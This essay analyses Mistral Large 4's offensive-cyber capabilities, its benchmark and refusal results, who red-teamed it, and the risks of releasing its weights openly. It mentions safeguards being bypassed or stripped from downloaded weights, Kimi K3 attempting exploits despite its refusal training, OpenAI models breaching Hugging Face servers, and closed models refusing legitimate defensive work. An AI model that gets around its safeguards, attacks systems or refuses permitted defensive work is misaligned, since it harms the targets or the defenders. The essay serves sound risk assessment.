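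AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides other evidence about GPT-6 Astra. It describes an attack on a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI calls this its hardest range to date, and GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6 Astra is thus one of the most capable attackers that AISI has tested, even though it scored almost no points on CyberGym-E2E.

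Refusals on one test can also distort the whole index. Artificial Analysis displays safety blocks separately from successes, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss them. If the three tests count equally, a model that could have scored 80% on CyberGym-E2E loses about 27 points on the index by refusing that test. That is more than the 17-point gap between Large 4 and Beam, the lowest-scoring model on Mistral's chart.

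The same assumption gives a rough idea of how Large 4 did on the other two tests:

$$\frac{3 \times 51 - 79}{2} = 37$$

GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 36% on the index but only 29% on CyberGym-E2E, so it would have averaged about 40% on the index's other two tests. Large 4's 15-point lead over GLM-5.3 would then come entirely from CyberGym-E2E. GLM-5.3's sibling, GLM-5.3 Flash, scored 74% on CyberGym-E2E, so GLM-5.3's low score may not be due to a lack of skill. Refusals could explain the difference between the two, though Mistral's chart doesn't give the cause.

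A bank choosing a tool can reasonably count refusals as failures, since a skilled model that refuses to help is useless to it. Even then, the result may depend on the bank's contract, as OpenAI has given BBVA and several other large European firms access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Someone estimating danger needs to measure skill and refusals separately, especially for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals.

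### From finding flaws to attacking

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker has to find a weakness and then design an exploit for it. The Cyber Index covers the first step, but Artificial Analysis doesn't ask any model to build a working exploit.

CyberGym-E2E comes closest to the second part because the model has to reproduce the flaw, typically by making the program crash. In ExploitBench, which the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3, reproducing a crash is an early step. The model must then gain free read and write access to the target's memory, take control of which instructions the program runs next, and finally run its own code. Large 4 could do very well on CyberGym-E2E and still fail at any of these later steps.

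The models in the Cyber Index also get the source code. An attacker has that for open-source software, but usually not for a company's private website or internal systems.

One outside test comes closer to those conditions. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives each model 100 deliberately flawed websites and programming interfaces, with no source code and no hints. Each target has four stages, from the first break to the completed attack, and the model gets credit only if it proves all four. In the results of 25 November, Large 4 solved three of the 100 targets. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 21, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, 12.

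DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is only six points ahead of Large 4 on the Cyber Index, but it solved seven times as many of BB Arena's targets. Large 4 may be much better at reading code than at attacking a system from outside. It may also have refused some of the targets, which would have lowered its score here, just as its rivals' caution helped it on CyberGym-E2E. BB Arena sells similar exercises for training AI models, so it has a commercial interest in a test that is hard for current models, but that wouldn't explain why Large 4 did worse than DeepSeek's model.

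Large 4's result of three out of 100 is the best public evidence against it being an exceptional hacker. But this is only one test with one set-up, and nobody seems to have tried specifically to get the best performance from Large 4.

### Where Large 4 still trails

Large 4 generally trails the leading closed models. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of practical command-line work, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Mistral itself published a blind comparison of coding answers in which graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis rated the preview about level with GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but found that it cost over four times as much per task as open models of similar intelligence.

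Mistral no longer trails other open-weight developers, at least in coding. GLM-5.3 scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Kimi K3 scored 21%. Graders preferred Large 4's code to that of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

AISI probably passed over Mistral's models in the spring because none was a candidate for the strongest open model. That reason had weakened by late October, when Large 4 was close to the top of a public security index and at the top of Mistral's chart for Terminal-Bench.

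### Who tested Large 4 before its release?

When Mistral opened the preview, it said it was red-teaming the model (testing it by trying to make it do harm) with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These groups would use a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

The public knows little about who these testers were. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Mistral has since named at least one company that tested Large 4, the American consultancy Booz Allen, which used its internal benchmark for analysing source code. In a comment that Mistral published with the weights, Booz Allen says that Large 4 found about as large a share of vulnerabilities as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost, but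 gives no score.

Booz Allen could have run a more relevant test. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents a Cyber Weapon Index and uses it to compare the offensive abilities of AI models. The attack it describes runs from scouting a target to controlling the whole network. Large 4's result on that index would be much better evidence of danger than Booz Allen's comment on source code.

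The most important finding appears to have come from Mistral. *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that Mistral noticed that Large 4 could potentially help carry out real attacks. In the requests Mistral monitored, Large 4 refused to help attack live targets, and Mistral planned to keep improving the safeguards.

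So Mistral itself thinks that its model may have a dangerous capability. Antipov doesn't say how much Large 4 could help, whom it could help, or what kind of attack Mistral had in mind. The reassuring half of the finding also depends on conditions that don't hold once people download the model. Mistral can't see the requests they send to their own copies, and those copies may no longer refuse harmful ones.

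The testers had little time. The preview opened 17 working days before Mistral released the weights, while the EU code treats 20 as suitable for most tests. Some testers may have started earlier. Mistral also kept training the model throughout this period, so a tester who finished in the second week had tested a different version from the one released.

After the release, Mistral gave the security company Orange Cyberdefense early access to a specialised version of Large 4. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reports that the first projects will include authorised break-in tests and investigations after an attack. Orange plans to test the model's security and keep its experts in charge of critical actions. Orange may learn a lot about Large 4's offensive capabilities, but it is a customer developing services with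 Mistral and has no obvious reason to publish unwelcome results.

AISI does not appear to have published anything on Large 4. It is harder to tell whether other bodies have tested it, because CAISI reportedly had to pause its public reports in June and METR sometimes publishes results months after a model's release. The EU's AI Office may already have Mistral's own test results, because Large 4 probably falls under the safety chapter of the EU code.

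The pre-release testing that Mistral described was also about hacking. SecureBio's refusal study covered three earlier Mistral models, which refused only about a tenth of the dangerous biology prompts. A high refusal rate for cyber requests doesn't show that Large 4 is any stricter about biology than they were.

### The comparison with Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, which would let anyone keep a permanent copy, was still four days away, so the public could read how far the model got in a simulated attack before that date. Mistral previewed Large 4 for more than twice as long as Moonshot planned to wait between releasing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, so a similar assessment of Large 4 should have been possible.

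The table compares the two models. A dash means no public result is known. The first three rows come from Mistral's charts, and the last two from the institutes.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 21% | 41% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 41% | 51% |
| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | 94% | 97% |
| ExploitBench | 32% | – |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | – |

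According to the institutes, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own. Large 4 beat Kimi K3 on both capability tests they share, but it may not be able to carry out the same attacks, since Kimi K3's successor solved four times as many targets as Large 4 on BB Arena.

The refusal rates are a better reason for concern. Mistral measured them on the cyber-related prompts from three public tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Large 4 refused 97% of those prompts, only three points more than Kimi K3's 94%. Yet when the institutes told Kimi K3 to develop exploits and attack a network, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Large 4's refusal rate may be a reasonable guide to how it responds to a plainly malicious request, but relying on that rate for an agent working through a long attack would be risky.

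Mistral's figure also doesn't show how often Large 4 still refuses when a user is determined to get around its refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a refusal index in December that includes common tricks for doing this. A score for Large 4 on that part of the index would be more useful than another average over standard prompts.

A proper range test would be cheap. The institutes limited Kimi K3 to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. Antipov gives Mistral's price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output. If nearly all the tokens were input, as is usual when an agent keeps rereading its history, one attempt would cost about $70 and ten attempts about $700. Staff time would cost much more, but AISI already has the range and the software to run it.

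AISI chose another Chinese model instead. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to do so. If AISI could study only one open-weight model that autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably the right choice, and BB Arena's results support that. The decision fits the simple explanation that testers choose the strongest model, though Large 4 was strong enough to deserve its own test.

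### A model that changed during its preview

Between the preview and the release, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours whatever worked. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%. Like the benchmark's tasks, attacking a network involves a long series of commands in which the model has to notice and recover from errors. An outside body that tested only the preview would probably have understated what the released model could do.

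The two scores are an uncertain measure of the improvement. Mistral first credited the 28% to a private run by Artificial Analysis and later labelled it self-reported. Mistral also reported a score of 49.8% for the preview on a wider coding index, the simple average of Terminal-Bench and two other tests. The released model scored 48% on Artificial Analysis' coding index. If that index still gave three tests equal weight, the other two scores must have fallen by about nine points on average while Terminal-Bench rose by 13. The test revision that LeMagIT mentions is a more likely explanation than such a large decline, but it makes any comparison between the two versions less exact.

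On CyberGym-E2E, the score fell from 82% to 79%, a difference of about four tasks out of 131, which chance could easily explain. The extra training therefore seems to have improved Large 4's command-line work without visibly affecting its ability to find and patch memory flaws, perhaps because it had little room left to improve.

Mistral says the gains from reinforcement learning are continuing "with no signs of saturation". Anyone with enough computing power can now continue the training, including on attack tasks, so even a thorough test of the released weights would measure only what the model can do before further training.

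### The argument over open release

Mistral's best argument is that defenders need to do things that look like attacks. Security teams often have to trigger a flaw to prove it is real, and closed models may refuse to help. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, after OpenAI models breached its servers during testing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

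Access can also disappear for political reasons. In June an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. A bank that runs Large 4 on its own machines doesn't face that risk, and it doesn't have to send its source code to anyone. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 to test whether their own applications can be broken into.

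Mistral adds that attackers already get around the safeguards on closed models, so those models' refusals may hinder honest defenders more than criminals. This argument has some merit, but the developer of a closed model can ban a user it catches and fix the weakness that user exploited, while Mistral can do neither for a downloaded copy.

The Hugging Face case also gives Mistral only limited support, because Hugging Face's staff had found an open model that worked three months before Large 4 existed. If Large 4 adds little risk because attackers can use Chinese models, it also adds little benefit for defenders who can use the same ones. Mistral's real benefit is to give a choice to organisations that can't or won't run Chinese software. Stock encourages worry about Chinese models, arguing that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets and that China might restrict exports.

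AISI makes the opposing case that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A firm whose open-weight models catch up with closed ones also gives defenders less time to prepare, whatever its intentions.

Mistral's release did not give attackers a capable free model much sooner, if at all, than they would otherwise have had one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better on both the Cyber Index and BB Arena, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so an attacker who wanted a free model had stronger options within weeks. But a developer needs to know how its model compares with those options at carrying out attacks before it can argue that releasing the model adds little risk, and the public results for Large 4 are mostly about defence.

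An organised group could run the model without much difficulty. Mistral offers a compressed version that needs four high-end Nvidia chips, which a criminal could rent. The licence allows further training.

Mistral's plans are hard to reconcile with its case for openness. It is preparing a separate version for break-in tests and simulated attacks, which it will give only to vetted companies for use on their own systems or with the owner's explicit consent. Mistral evidently accepts that some cyber abilities are too risky to give to everyone. It has not published results showing why the weights it released on 29 October are safe enough for open release, or how much work it would take to turn them into something like the restricted version.
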